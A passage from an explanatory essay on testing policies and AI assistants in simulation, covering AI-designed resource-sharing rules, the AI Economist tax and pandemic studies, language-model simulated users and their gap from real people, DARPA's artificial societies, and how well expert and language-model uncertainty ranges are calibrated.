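where R is the number of flowers in the field, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round, and C is what all four returned. If w is 1, everybody gets an equal share. If w is 0, offers are proportional to what players returned. The program drew a new w for each game, so the recordings showed how people respond to a whole range of institutions. The previous methods in this field of research had mostly varied the people or their circumstances.

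The first experiment put 640 new people into 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Under equal sharing, only 5% of groups kept the field from running out for all 40 rounds. Under the proportional rule, 60% did, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing afterwards. The learned rule produced total earnings about 150% greater than the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules, and spread them more evenly.

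For all four rules, the simulated and real results overlapped closely in earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the time at which the field ran out. Exploratory tests had already shown that the learned rule was strong, so this was not a completely blind prediction. A second experiment tested the simulator on a rule it had never met. The team had noticed that the learned rule shared more equally when the field was full and cut off uncooperative players only briefly. They imitated this with the formula above by setting

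w = (R/200)²²

With 180 flowers in the field, w is 0.10, so offers are almost proportional. It rises to 0.32 with 190 flowers and to 1 with 200. This simple rule earned about as much as the learned one in simulation, and also did so with real people.

The wide range of institutions in the recordings probably helped. Planners rarely have such data, because a country normally has one tax system at a time and doesn't randomly assign a different one to each town.

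### The rule people preferred

In a third experiment, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues retrained the learned rule on 990 games, then tested it and the simple rule on 80 groups each. Groups earned slightly more under the learned rule, but their earnings were less equal. When asked afterwards, people clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

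The instructions may have contributed to this preference. Players under the simple rule read how the manager would respond to a full or an empty field, while those under the learned rule read only that the manager wanted everybody to make as much money as possible. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish whether players disliked the learned rule itself or the lack of an explanation. A government would also have difficulty explaining such a rule, though, since nobody can summarize a neural network's behaviour accurately in a leaflet.

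The team discovered the preference by asking people, and no amount of training in this simulator could have revealed it. The score counted the flowers that players kept. The simulated players reacted to offers, but they had no opinion of the rule and no way to act on one. Because the simulator had no variable for acceptance, the error was structural, and no range for w could have fixed it.

Players could not refuse a rule in the game, so being unpopular did not lower a rule's earnings. Outside the game, residents can ignore an evacuation plan they consider unfair, and voters can remove a government over a tax. The rule with the highest simulated earnings may therefore earn less than a more popular one, or never come into force.

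Planners can include acceptance in a simulation, as the votes in the investment game show, but they need data on what people object to. The simulated voters in that game voted based only on payouts. In the real votes, payouts relative to starting coins were the most consistent predictor, but against two of the rivals the learned rule won more support than payouts could explain. People's votes also correlated with their answers about fairness and predictability.

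### A tax tried on people and a pandemic plan tried only in simulation

In the AI Economist, a Salesforce Research project, simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, build houses and pay income tax. A simulated government sets the tax rates and shares the revenue equally. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes how the workers and the government were trained together by trial and error. Early in training, the workers faced highly random taxes so that they would learn to respond to many tax systems before the government began to optimize the rates. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes how the workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income from one year to another.

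In one simulated world with four workers, the learned taxes improved the balance of equality and productivity by 12% over a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested a learned tax, without retraining it, on paid online participants in the United States. The tax was competitive with the Saez formula on equality and productivity, and did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. People produced less than the simulated workers had, partly because they responded more slowly, so the simulation was a better guide to how the taxes compared than to how much people would produce.

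*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to the COVID-19 pandemic. Simulated governments of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., chose how strict their restrictions should be, and a simulated federal government chose how much to pay people. The simulator calculated infections, deaths and unemployment from these choices. In simulation, the learned public policy led to considerably fewer deaths than the real one but more unemployment on average. It scored 4.7% higher than the real policy on the federal government's combined measure of health and economic output.

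The team then tested whether this gain depended on exact calibration. They changed how strongly restrictions affected infection rates and unemployment, and compared the learned policy with real public policies for each combination. The learned policy did better in most combinations and lost its advantage only when the changes were large. The team had not varied these quantities in this way during training, and mentioned domain randomization as one possible way to make such policies more robust.

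This kind of test is useful for rejecting plans. If a small error in the infection rate had wiped out the gain, nobody should have relied on the plan. The grid also shows which errors matter most and so are worth measuring. It cannot show how likely each combination is, or whether any of them matches the real situation.

Every combination also used the same equations, in which a given level of restrictions always has the same effect on infection, no matter how long people have lived with it. Trott and colleagues point out that people may tire of restrictions, so that a second lockdown works less well than the first. Multiplying the effect by a constant cannot reproduce this weakening over time. The equations also leave out infections that cross state lines and differences between social groups. A plan could pass the test at every point on the grid and still fail for any of these reasons.

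The team fitted the simulator to 2020 data and checked it against early 2021, when it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. But the country was living under the real measures, so the data could not show how people would have responded to the learned ones. The common-pool experiments provided this kind of evidence by putting new people under the new rule. Trott and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not endorse using the learned public policy in practice.

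### What players could not do

Even where simulation matched reality, the players had far fewer options than people living under an institution. They could see what everyone had received and contributed, and they knew how their earnings converted to money. A government, by contrast, doesn't know how much each resident values an hour of free time or a familiar school.

The games also lasted only about half an hour. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested default amounts for how much people take from a shared resource. A modest default reduced what people took at first, but the effect soon faded, so a brief trial could have made it look like a lasting success. A rule's results can also improve with longer exposure. When Koster, Pîslar and colleagues had groups play three games in a row, earnings rose under the learned rule and fell under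 the proportional one.

Players could not leave and take their coins elsewhere. Some dropped out of the experiment, and the researchers treated this as missing data. In the common-pool study, they excluded about 10% of games because someone had dropped out. Many of these people may have lost their connection or become bored. But the results of a real tax include people who move away or work unofficially.

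Players also could not lobby or rewrite the rules. The common-pool game had no communication, voting or punishment between players, and voters in the investment game chose between two rules the researchers supplied. If lobbying had been possible, a player with 10 coins in a group where the other three had 2 each would have had the motive and the means to campaign for a different rule.

Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, relax the ban on leaving, but only in simulation. Twenty members trade with and attack one another, using 100 sets of behavioural parameters that together approximate human play. Each member joins one of two institutions or neither, whichever seems likely to make them richer. The institutions charge fees, punish attacks and redistribute wealth.

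One institution redistributed wealth to reduce inequality, while the other paid members in proportion to their fees. About 70% of poor members joined the first, but hardly any rich ones did. The redistributive institution attracted slightly more members overall, yet held only 3.8% of society's wealth, compared with 13.9% for the other. A planner who designs a redistribution rule for players who cannot leave may therefore overestimate the wealth available to redistribute.

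When one of the institutions attacked non-members without cause, 87% of members joined it, largely because staying outside was dangerous. Counting members would be a poor way to model acceptance in a simulation, since people may join an institution they fear. Members in this model still cannot change an institution's rules, and the designers have not tested the model's predictions on people.

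## Language models as the simulated people

The simulated players in the investment and flower games could only take the actions their program allowed, such as contributing a number of coins. A planner would need simulated people who can misread an order, argue with it or ask a neighbour first, and nobody has equations for such behaviour. A language model might produce it, because it can respond to any message in words and has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The planner describes a character and a situation, and the model writes what that character says or does next.

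A program usually randomizes these simulated people by varying the persona, a short character description in the model's instructions. One run might draw an impatient student, and the next a retired teacher who distrusts officials. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares training on varied personas to domain randomization. One sentence in a persona can change dozens of behaviours at once, so the designer doesn't have to define a range for each. But the designer doesn't know in advance which behaviours the sentence will change, or by how much.

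Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and customer-service agents. Developers already train and test these systems with simulated users, and can check the results with real users.

### Training an assistant on simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user from copy to copy. Each practice conversation lasted up to five turns, and the simulated user had a goal, such as shortening a text, that the assistant could not see. Two other language models scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and training adjusted the assistant to raise the score.

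The team built four simulated users from the same language model:

- The plain role-player had instructions to act as a human user, and wrote every message itself.
- The second role-player started with a real person's opening message and wrote the rest.
- The third also started with a real message, but the program drew a persona for each conversation. The user could be impatient, type carelessly, wander off topic or follow the default instructions.
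- The fitted user had further training on about 269,000 real conversations, in which it learned to predict what people wrote next. It also started with a real message.

The team then recruited 283 people and assigned each a kind of writing, such as a blog post. Each person picked a topic from a list and worked on it with two unnamed assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so its training had no measurable benefit for people. The assistant trained with the fitted user won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

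Training would not have revealed the role-player's failure, because the assistant's score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant had learned what worked with that simulated user, much as the cooking policies trained with imitators did well with other imitators but badly with people.

The 283 people did not try the assistant trained with random personas. Suh and colleagues compared it with the other assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 recorded conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply and language models check that reply against a list of requirements. They also tested every assistant with a new simulated user, fitted to conversations from a later period.

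| Simulated user in training | Wins over untrained assistant, judged by people | Wins over untrained assistant, WildBench | Score with the new simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 50.6% | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real opening | not tested | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-player with random personas | not tested | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Fitted user | 58.1% | 68.4% | 82.8 |

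Random personas helped, but the real opening messages seem to have done more. Head to head on WildBench, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with only real openings 51% of the time, which could be chance. The persona-trained assistant lost to the one trained with the fitted user 58.5% of the time. The personas were drawn from only four characters, so this was a weak test of persona randomization in general.

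Using a larger language model to play the personas did not clearly improve results. When the team replaced the original model, which had 14 billion weights, with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion, the win rate on WildBench went from 61.3% to 60.0% and 63.3% respectively, differences that chance could explain. The fitted user did improve with size, from 67.9% at 7 billion weights to 75.0% at 32 billion. Larger models presumably write more fluently, but only the fitted ones had been trained to write like users.

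The fitted user learned how people responded to the assistants of 2023 and 2024. As training changes the assistant, conversations can move into situations those people never encountered, and the simulated replies may become unrealistic. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns from a real conversation, or repeatedly collecting new human data. The second remedy, also used in *HCMD-zero*, requires real trials that are safe and cheap.

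### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, all with the same agent.

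The team combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover how customers write, give information, ask for clarification and react to trouble. The other two cover how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best language model scored 76.0.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often. In one task, the agent asked a customer for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The human gave only the name and postcode, while GPT-4o replied in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. The human took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

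Such customers make the agent look better than it is. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The simulated customers also rated the agent more highly than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. A city that asks simulated residents whether they would accept an evacuation plan may get similarly favourable answers.

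The human customers were also playing a role, and all lived in the United States. Real customers with their own money at stake could differ from both groups and would probably be less patient than paid participants.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct one simulated customer, GPT-5-mini, by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. The table shows the results on 50 tasks.

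| | People | Default instructions | Corrected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness moved towards the human level, but doubt overshot it, and emotion fell even though the models were instructed to be frustrated. Such an instruction doesn't have a fixed effect the way setting a simulated puck's friction to 0.5 does, so a planner who varies personas has to measure each persona's effect.

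### Many draws from one narrow source

The transfer theorem requires the real world to be among the simulated versions, and more draws cannot help if their source leaves it out. Suppose real residents send the city messages of 1 to 80 words, while a language model in any persona writes 30 to 45. Even a million draws will not include a resident who answers only "no". An assistant trained on these draws may be robust to every simulated resident and still fail with that one.

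Large collections of personas can have this problem even before a model acts them out. *PersonaFactory* (2026) contains 743,010 personas from 177 countries, but they are younger, better educated and more comfortable with computers than a representative population. A city can reach such people most easily by phone. The residents the city most needs to plan for may be rare in the collection despite its size.

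The model that plays the personas then reduces their variety further. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a "strong pull toward the mean" in language models' writing, and counteracts it by searching for personas that cover the full range of possible people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) links the lack of variety to the training that makes a language model a helpful assistant. Developers want an assistant to be patient and explain things clearly, but these qualities are not typical of the people who use it.

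Simulated people's beliefs may be harder to vary than their manners. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared how real and simulated users react when an assistant challenges a position they have stated as their own. Real users pushed back more after a challenge, but the main simulated user, a GPT model, changed its behaviour far less. Whether it disputed a reply depended mostly on whether the assistant was factually wrong, and it even corrected the position it was supposed to hold. Three other models came closer to real users, and instructions limiting what the main simulated user was supposed to know also helped. In an evacuation simulation, a resident who is supposed to believe that the fire will never cross the ridge might similarly abandon that belief because the model has information that contradicts it.

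If no persona can produce a behaviour, the error is structural, and fixing it requires changing the model itself. *AutoSim* (2026) found this with simulated users of a search engine, who averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. New instructions and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a program trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones could still do so easily. Changing the model's weights closed the gap.

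The errors also differ between groups of people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulated customers resembled some demographic and dialect groups more closely than others. A plan could therefore do well on average across simulated residents but fail a neighbourhood whose residents the model imitates badly.

### Whether newer models have solved this

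In Zhou and colleagues' results, newer models do not reliably score higher. Scores rose within the GPT family, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also found that GPT-5 imitated users hardly better than a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas training on human data helped.

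*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) found that the gap persisted with newer models on τ-bench. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82 to 84% of tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, compared with 63.6% with real people. Zhou and colleagues reported the same human figure for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If the 63.6% comes from that earlier test, some of the difference is due to the better agent, and the simulated customers may be no more lenient than before.

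Phan and colleagues also addressed this problem with human data. They trained a small model on real conversations, some of which came with the users' own reports of what they were thinking, and taught it 13 awkward habits found in real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through. It resembled people more closely than the much larger general-purpose models did. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine unfamiliar simulated users. This result is less direct evidence than Suh and colleagues' test with people because the users were simulated.

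Training a model on human data does not necessarily make it better at simulating people. Four models trained to imitate people scored only 47 to 67 on Zhou and colleagues' index. The agent succeeded less often with them than with real customers, apparently because the models could not follow the detailed instructions for each task. A model trained on casual chats may therefore simulate customers poorly, and presumably evacuees even worse.

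### Choosing personas by comparing them with people

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* is the strongest evidence in favour of random personas. Its designers did not write the personas themselves. They wrote a program that generates personas for any task, then let a language model revise the program repeatedly:

1. The program produces several personas for a task, such as a terse customer and a sceptical one.
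2. A simulated customer with each persona talks to the agent.
3. A script reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the customer pushes back.
4. The program's score rises if the conversations look human to a trained classifier, and if together they cover the variety in real conversations.
5. The language model sees the best and worst conversations and edits the program, which starts the next round.

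The coverage part of the score depends on this error:

error = average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one + average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one

The first term penalizes a set of personas that leaves out some kind of real customer, so it is large for ten near-identical personas. The second penalizes personas unlike any real customer, so it is large for ten wildly exaggerated ones.

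People who read the conversations took the simulated customer for a human 80% of the time, nearly twice as often as with default simulated customers. Agents trained with these personas also had 23% higher task success with live human users than agents trained in the default way. Random personas can therefore improve how agents perform with people, at least when real conversations guide the choice of personas.

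The personas changed only how customers communicated. For a given task, every customer had the same goal and facts, and the agent's correct action was the same. Residents of a city also differ in what they want and whom they believe, and 19 measures of writing style would not show whether the personas cover those differences. A planner could add measures of what residents want and whom they believe, but would need records of real people in a similar situation for comparison.

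### Typing errors and broken tools

Developers have also randomized the technical environment of language-model agents, which is closer to the original method in robotics. *AgentRobustBench* alters 199 tasks in which an agent must call the right software tool, using 22 kinds of disturbance based on bug reports and earlier studies. Across 21 models, typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Decoy tools with the same or similar names mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, temporary failures such as timeouts by about 30, and misleading labels by about 40.

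The designers then trained a small model on tasks with 16 of these disturbances, leaving out the temporary failures. Its accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed the same, and its average accuracy on disturbed ones rose from 40% to 46%. Temporary failures also reduced its accuracy by less than before, 23 points instead of 32, even without training on them. The model gave up less often after an error message, which suggests it had become more persistent.

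A further test measured how much this kind of transfer helps. Without special training, the model chose correctly in 19% of tasks with misleading labels. Including misleading labels in the training raised this to 30%. Training on other disturbances raised it to 23%, roughly a third of that gain.

These disturbances resemble sensor noise and a slipping motor more than social uncertainty. When a request contains a typing error or a tool times out, the agent should do what it would have done otherwise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, recommend adding noise that leaves the correct action unchanged. The correct action stays the same even in their most social example, in which users wrote in Chinese instead of English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% because the model often filled in Chinese values where the tool expected English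 ones.

Social uncertainty often affects which action is correct. The right response to residents who stay behind, for example, depends on whether they lack cars or distrust the city. Residents' trust also depends partly on how the city has treated them, while the timeout occurs regardless of the agent's policy. Success with garbled requests is therefore weak evidence that the same training would make a plan robust to a change in public trust.

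### A graduation ceremony with 13,000 simulated guests

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of building simulations with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The first version had 100 simulated students discussing a lockdown online, to show the team how misinformation might spread. The team considered the problem important but did not trust the simulation. Much of the real discussion would happen in private channels, so they could not check whether the simulated rumours were realistic.

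The team turned instead to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch every year. A language model generated each guest's intended destination and messages to friends, while ordinary code moved the guests through a model of the stadium. When the team saw early versions, they pointed out that aisles, guests with disabilities and volunteer coordinators were missing. They had not thought to mention these in interviews.

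The most serious omission was the guests' families. Early versions contained only students, but more than half of the people at the real ceremony were family or friends. Many students went to find them afterwards, which caused the worst crowding. Varying the students' personas could not have revealed this, because the simulation left out the people the students were looking for. Li and colleagues added families, bringing the total to about 13,000 guests, and the team judged that the simulated crowd then left the stadium much as the real one did.

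Recordings of the simulations helped train volunteers by showing them where crowds were likely to form. Comparing emergencies led the team to write different procedures for severe weather and bomb threats. The team also used the simulation to test changes to the building. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit let 80% of guests leave in 23% less time, while moving the coordinators made little difference. Opening the exit also helped in a bomb threat unless the bomb was near it, so it was a fairly robust choice. The university began reviewing whether opening it was feasible.

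None of these uses required an accurate forecast. A training video is useful if it shows a plausible crowd, and the volunteers can adapt when the real crowd behaves differently. Comparing exits depends more on the simulation, but it also depends on the stadium's layout, which the team could measure.

The simulated emergencies remain unchecked. The simulation's agreement with an ordinary graduation gave the team confidence to explore bomb threats, but the way guests leave after a ceremony provides little evidence about how frightened people behave. If the simulated guests were as cooperative as Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers, they would follow announcements too readily. Li and colleagues also did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

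They expect such simulations to be most useful where planners can observe a routine version of the event and have the authority to make changes, as in managing hospital beds or crowds on public transport. They expect them to be less useful for national security strategy or long-term climate adaptation, which often have no routine version for comparison and no single office in control.

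## Whether the right variables and ranges can be found

An early version of the simulated graduation ceremony left out the guests' families. They were added after the emergency team, who had watched the real ceremony for years, noticed the omission. Planners usually can't check a simulator this way, since nobody has a complete list of the causes at work in a real society. DARPA, the US defence research agency, avoided this problem by having researchers study artificial societies whose causes the judges knew.

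### Four artificial societies

In DARPA's Ground Truth program, four teams each programmed a society:

- In the urban society, people went to work and restaurants, made friends and caught diseases.
- In the financial one, groups competed for income and regions held elections.
- In the disaster society, people tried to protect themselves and their families from hurricanes.
- In the conflict society, a state in crisis faced an insurgency and food shortages.

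Other teams then studied these societies without seeing the code. They could request surveys, records and experiments, but had to go through intermediaries. The program lasted 30 months and had three phases, each with three tests:

1. **Explain:** Draw a diagram of the society's variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from A to B was correct if the program used A to calculate B.
2. **Predict:** Forecast what would happen next, or what would happen if something changed.
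3. **Prescribe:** Recommend actions to reach a goal, such as fewer casualties. The programmers then carried out these actions in the artificial society.

*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the two main research teams, one led by the University of Chicago and the other by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across both teams and all three phases.

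| Society | Variables found | Causal links found | Acceptable predictions | Acceptable prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 17–45% | 4–17% | 4–35% | 25–100% |
| Financial governance | 36–58% | 2–15% | 11–75% | 33–83% |
| Disaster response | 30–62% | 6–24% | 13–44% | 40–87% |
| Geopolitical conflict | 6–47% | 0–27% | not scored | not scored |

The highest score for causal links, 27%, comes from the conflict society, where a problem with the simulation prevented the judges from scoring predictions and prescriptions. The teams also proposed many links that did not exist. At best, 43% of a team's proposed links were real.

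In the other three societies, the teams found on average 12% of the causal links, and 27% of their predictions and 65% of their prescriptions fell within the acceptable range. The judges set different questions for each test, so easier prescription questions may explain some of the difference. In one extreme case, in the second phase, the Johns Hopkins team got 4% of its predictions about the urban society right and 100% of its prescriptions.

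### Why advice could succeed where explanation failed

*Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) concludes from the Chicago team's experience that the three tasks of explanation, prediction and prescription were only loosely related. The explanation test weighted every causal link equally, however little it affected the outcome. To prescribe well, a team only needed to know the strongest effects of its available actions. In the third phase, the Chicago team's predictive model of the urban society was disappointing, but the team still made good prescriptions using logic and rough estimates of how well each type of measure worked.

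In one task, the teams had to choose 200 inhabitants who would form as many friendships as possible during 30 days with nobody else around. A random selection averaged 5.05 friends per person. The Chicago team could test four selections in the society before submitting a final one. The first three used ideas such as matching the population's mix of ages and incomes, and averaged 5.87 to 6.36 friends. The fourth chose people from clusters of homes whose residents had many friends, and averaged 15.04. The team submitted a variation on the fourth, which averaged 14.10.

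This success depended on trials in the society itself, which planners rarely get. Three of the four ideas hardly helped, and without the trials the team might have submitted one of those three.

The results still offer some hope of finding robust plans, because a simulator that includes the strongest causes may rank plans correctly even if its forecasts are poor. Similarly, the simulated workers in the AI Economist were a better guide to which tax was best than to how much people would produce.

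But a variable that seems unimportant for one question can matter for the next. The urban society had an entire process for eating, which the Chicago team never discovered because it thought knowing about restaurant visits was enough. In the third phase, this process was crucial to how disease spread. If the team had built a simulator and randomized all its parameters, every version would have lacked the process.

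The team also got some rules of behaviour wrong. It thought people in the urban society sought out others like themselves, but similar people met because they chose similar places. Trying to create friendships by introducing similar people could therefore fail where changing the places would work. In the conflict society, the team assumed that people had stable goals, but their goals changed with their experiences.

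The artificial societies were in some ways harder to study than real ones. Their designers did not try to make them realistic, so ordinary knowledge of people could mislead researchers. For example, one variable indicated that a person had a child, but in the program this only meant higher expenses. Researchers also couldn't spend time among the inhabitants, as they could in a real town, where they might notice a process they had missed. But a real society has far more causes than these programs, and there is no judge to check the answers.

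### Whether more data helped

The research teams thought they needed more data, so the program gave them more with each phase. By the third phase, they had all the observable data about each society for the prediction and prescription tests. Naugle and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of data and any of the scores.

This is only weak evidence that data does not help. In the three societies with complete scores, the average share of acceptable predictions was 21% in the first phase, 16% in the second and 43% in the third, when the teams received the full data. Predictions improved in the third phase even though the societies had become more complex, but the questions had also changed and the teams had gained experience, so the cause is unclear.

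A third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, provided a more direct comparison by analysing the data that each of the main teams had collected in the first phase, and then the full data. In the disaster society, the full data raised the share of variables the team found from 31–41% to 74%, and the share of causal links from 14–16% to 26%. In the financial society, both shares fell slightly.

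The sample is too small to answer the question. Two teams, three societies and three phases give only 18 scores each for prediction and prescription, while Naugle and colleagues considered about 20 possible explanations for the scores. They found, for example, that knowing more of the true variables was associated with better prescriptions, but only in an analysis that combined several factors. With so few scores, such a combination can fit by chance.

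### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Once planners have chosen the variables, they need a range for each. If they ask experts for ranges that are 80% likely to contain the true value, about 80% of the ranges should contain it. Researchers can check this by collecting many ranges and comparing them with the eventual outcomes.

Recchia, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, clinicians and other specialists in April 2020. For each of four questions about infections and deaths by the end of the year, the experts gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the question, 36 to 57% of the experts' ranges contained the answer, compared with 8 to 20% of the public's. The typical expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK,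 and the official count was 75,346.

These were quick answers from experts recruited on social media, not from government advisers. The figures used as the correct answers to three of the questions were also estimates. But planners often have to rely on quick judgements in an emergency, and the experts had relevant training.

National security officials are also overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over 40 countries. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true less than 60% of the time. The officials gave probabilities rather than ranges, but a planner who asks whether an agency will cooperate needs this kind of judgement. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, so planners should at least train their experts before asking for their judgements.

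In economics, the measured accuracy of forecasters' confidence depends on how far ahead they forecast and how researchers test it. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a less favourable study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. Both analyses use the same long-running survey, but the second counts correct answers instead of comparing uncertainty with the size of the errors.

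### Better ways to set a range

Statistical models can produce more reliable ranges than experts when there are long records. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* used older data to forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Ranges from simple models that extended past cost trends contained the actual cost much more often than experts' ranges did.

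Fertility has even longer records. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), three statistical models produced 80% and 95% ranges that, on average, contained close to 80% and 95% of later observations. But the share varied widely between populations. One model's 95% ranges contained every observation in 57% of populations, but fewer than 80% of observations in 6% of them. A planner for a single country does not know in advance whether that country is one of the exceptions.

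Planners can also ask experts about things they know better than the quantity being estimated. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customized, rather than what it would cost in the future. They then used data on other technologies to turn the answers into cost ranges. When they tested the method on wind and solar power, the ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. A city could similarly ask residents whether they own a car or have pets, then use data from past fires to estimate compliance. This works only if the link between those facts and compliance is the same in the new place.

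Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, warn against averaging the endpoints of different experts' ranges. If one expert expects a delay of 0 to 1 hours and another expects 10 to 11, this gives a range of 5 to 6 hours, which both consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each possible delay is better because it preserves their disagreement.

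### Ranges from AI forecasters

Language models can easily propose ranges for thousands of parameters, but the available tests show that they are overconfident too. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions with numerical answers and let them search older news articles. The models had to give ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst did so 61.5% of the time. Newer models from the same company generally did better than older ones, so models released since may come closer to 90%.

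The models' ranges were also less reliable for large answers. Most models' ranges contained the true answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but for answers above 100,000, most models' ranges did so less than 65% of the time. Ranges for a percentage of residents may therefore be more reliable than ranges for the number of people on the road.

Asking a model to be more careful may not help. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small, now outdated models on estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time, hardly more often than ranges meant to contain it 90% of the time.

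Epstein and colleagues corrected this using the models' past errors. On 500 questions with known answers, they measured how far outside the range each answer fell. They then chose a distance q large enough for 99% of these questions and widened each new range from [L, U] to

[L − q, U + q]

The new ranges contained the true value about 99% of the time. The method works for any forecaster, human or machine, but only if the new questions resemble the old ones. A planner could use it for ambulance delays, where there are thousands of past cases, but may not be able to use it for the response to a new kind of tax, where there may be none.

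### Ten ranges at once

A simulator usually has many parameters, and all their true values may need to lie within their ranges. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

P = pⁿ

where p is the chance that a single range contains the true value and n is the number of parameters.

| Chance for each range | 3 parameters | 10 parameters | 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1% |
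| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

If each of ten parameter ranges has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the real combination lies outside the simulated set 89% of the time. Overconfidence makes this much worse. If each range contains the true value only 40% of the time, as on some of the COVID-19 questions, all ten will be right about once in 10,000 cases.

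A planner could respond by using 99% ranges for every parameter. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 99% range is about twice as wide as an 80% range. With ten parameters, the set of possible combinations then becomes about 1,000 times larger. The planner would face the same problem that the robot experiments had with wide ranges.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, all ten ranges are right or wrong together, so the chance that all of them contain the truth is 80% rather than 11%. On average, two of the ten ranges are wrong with or without correlation. Correlation only affects whether the errors are spread across many plans or concentrated in a few plans where many ranges are wrong at once. With 99% ranges, the chance that all ten are right is at least 90% whatever the correlation, because ten risks of 1% add up to at most 10%.

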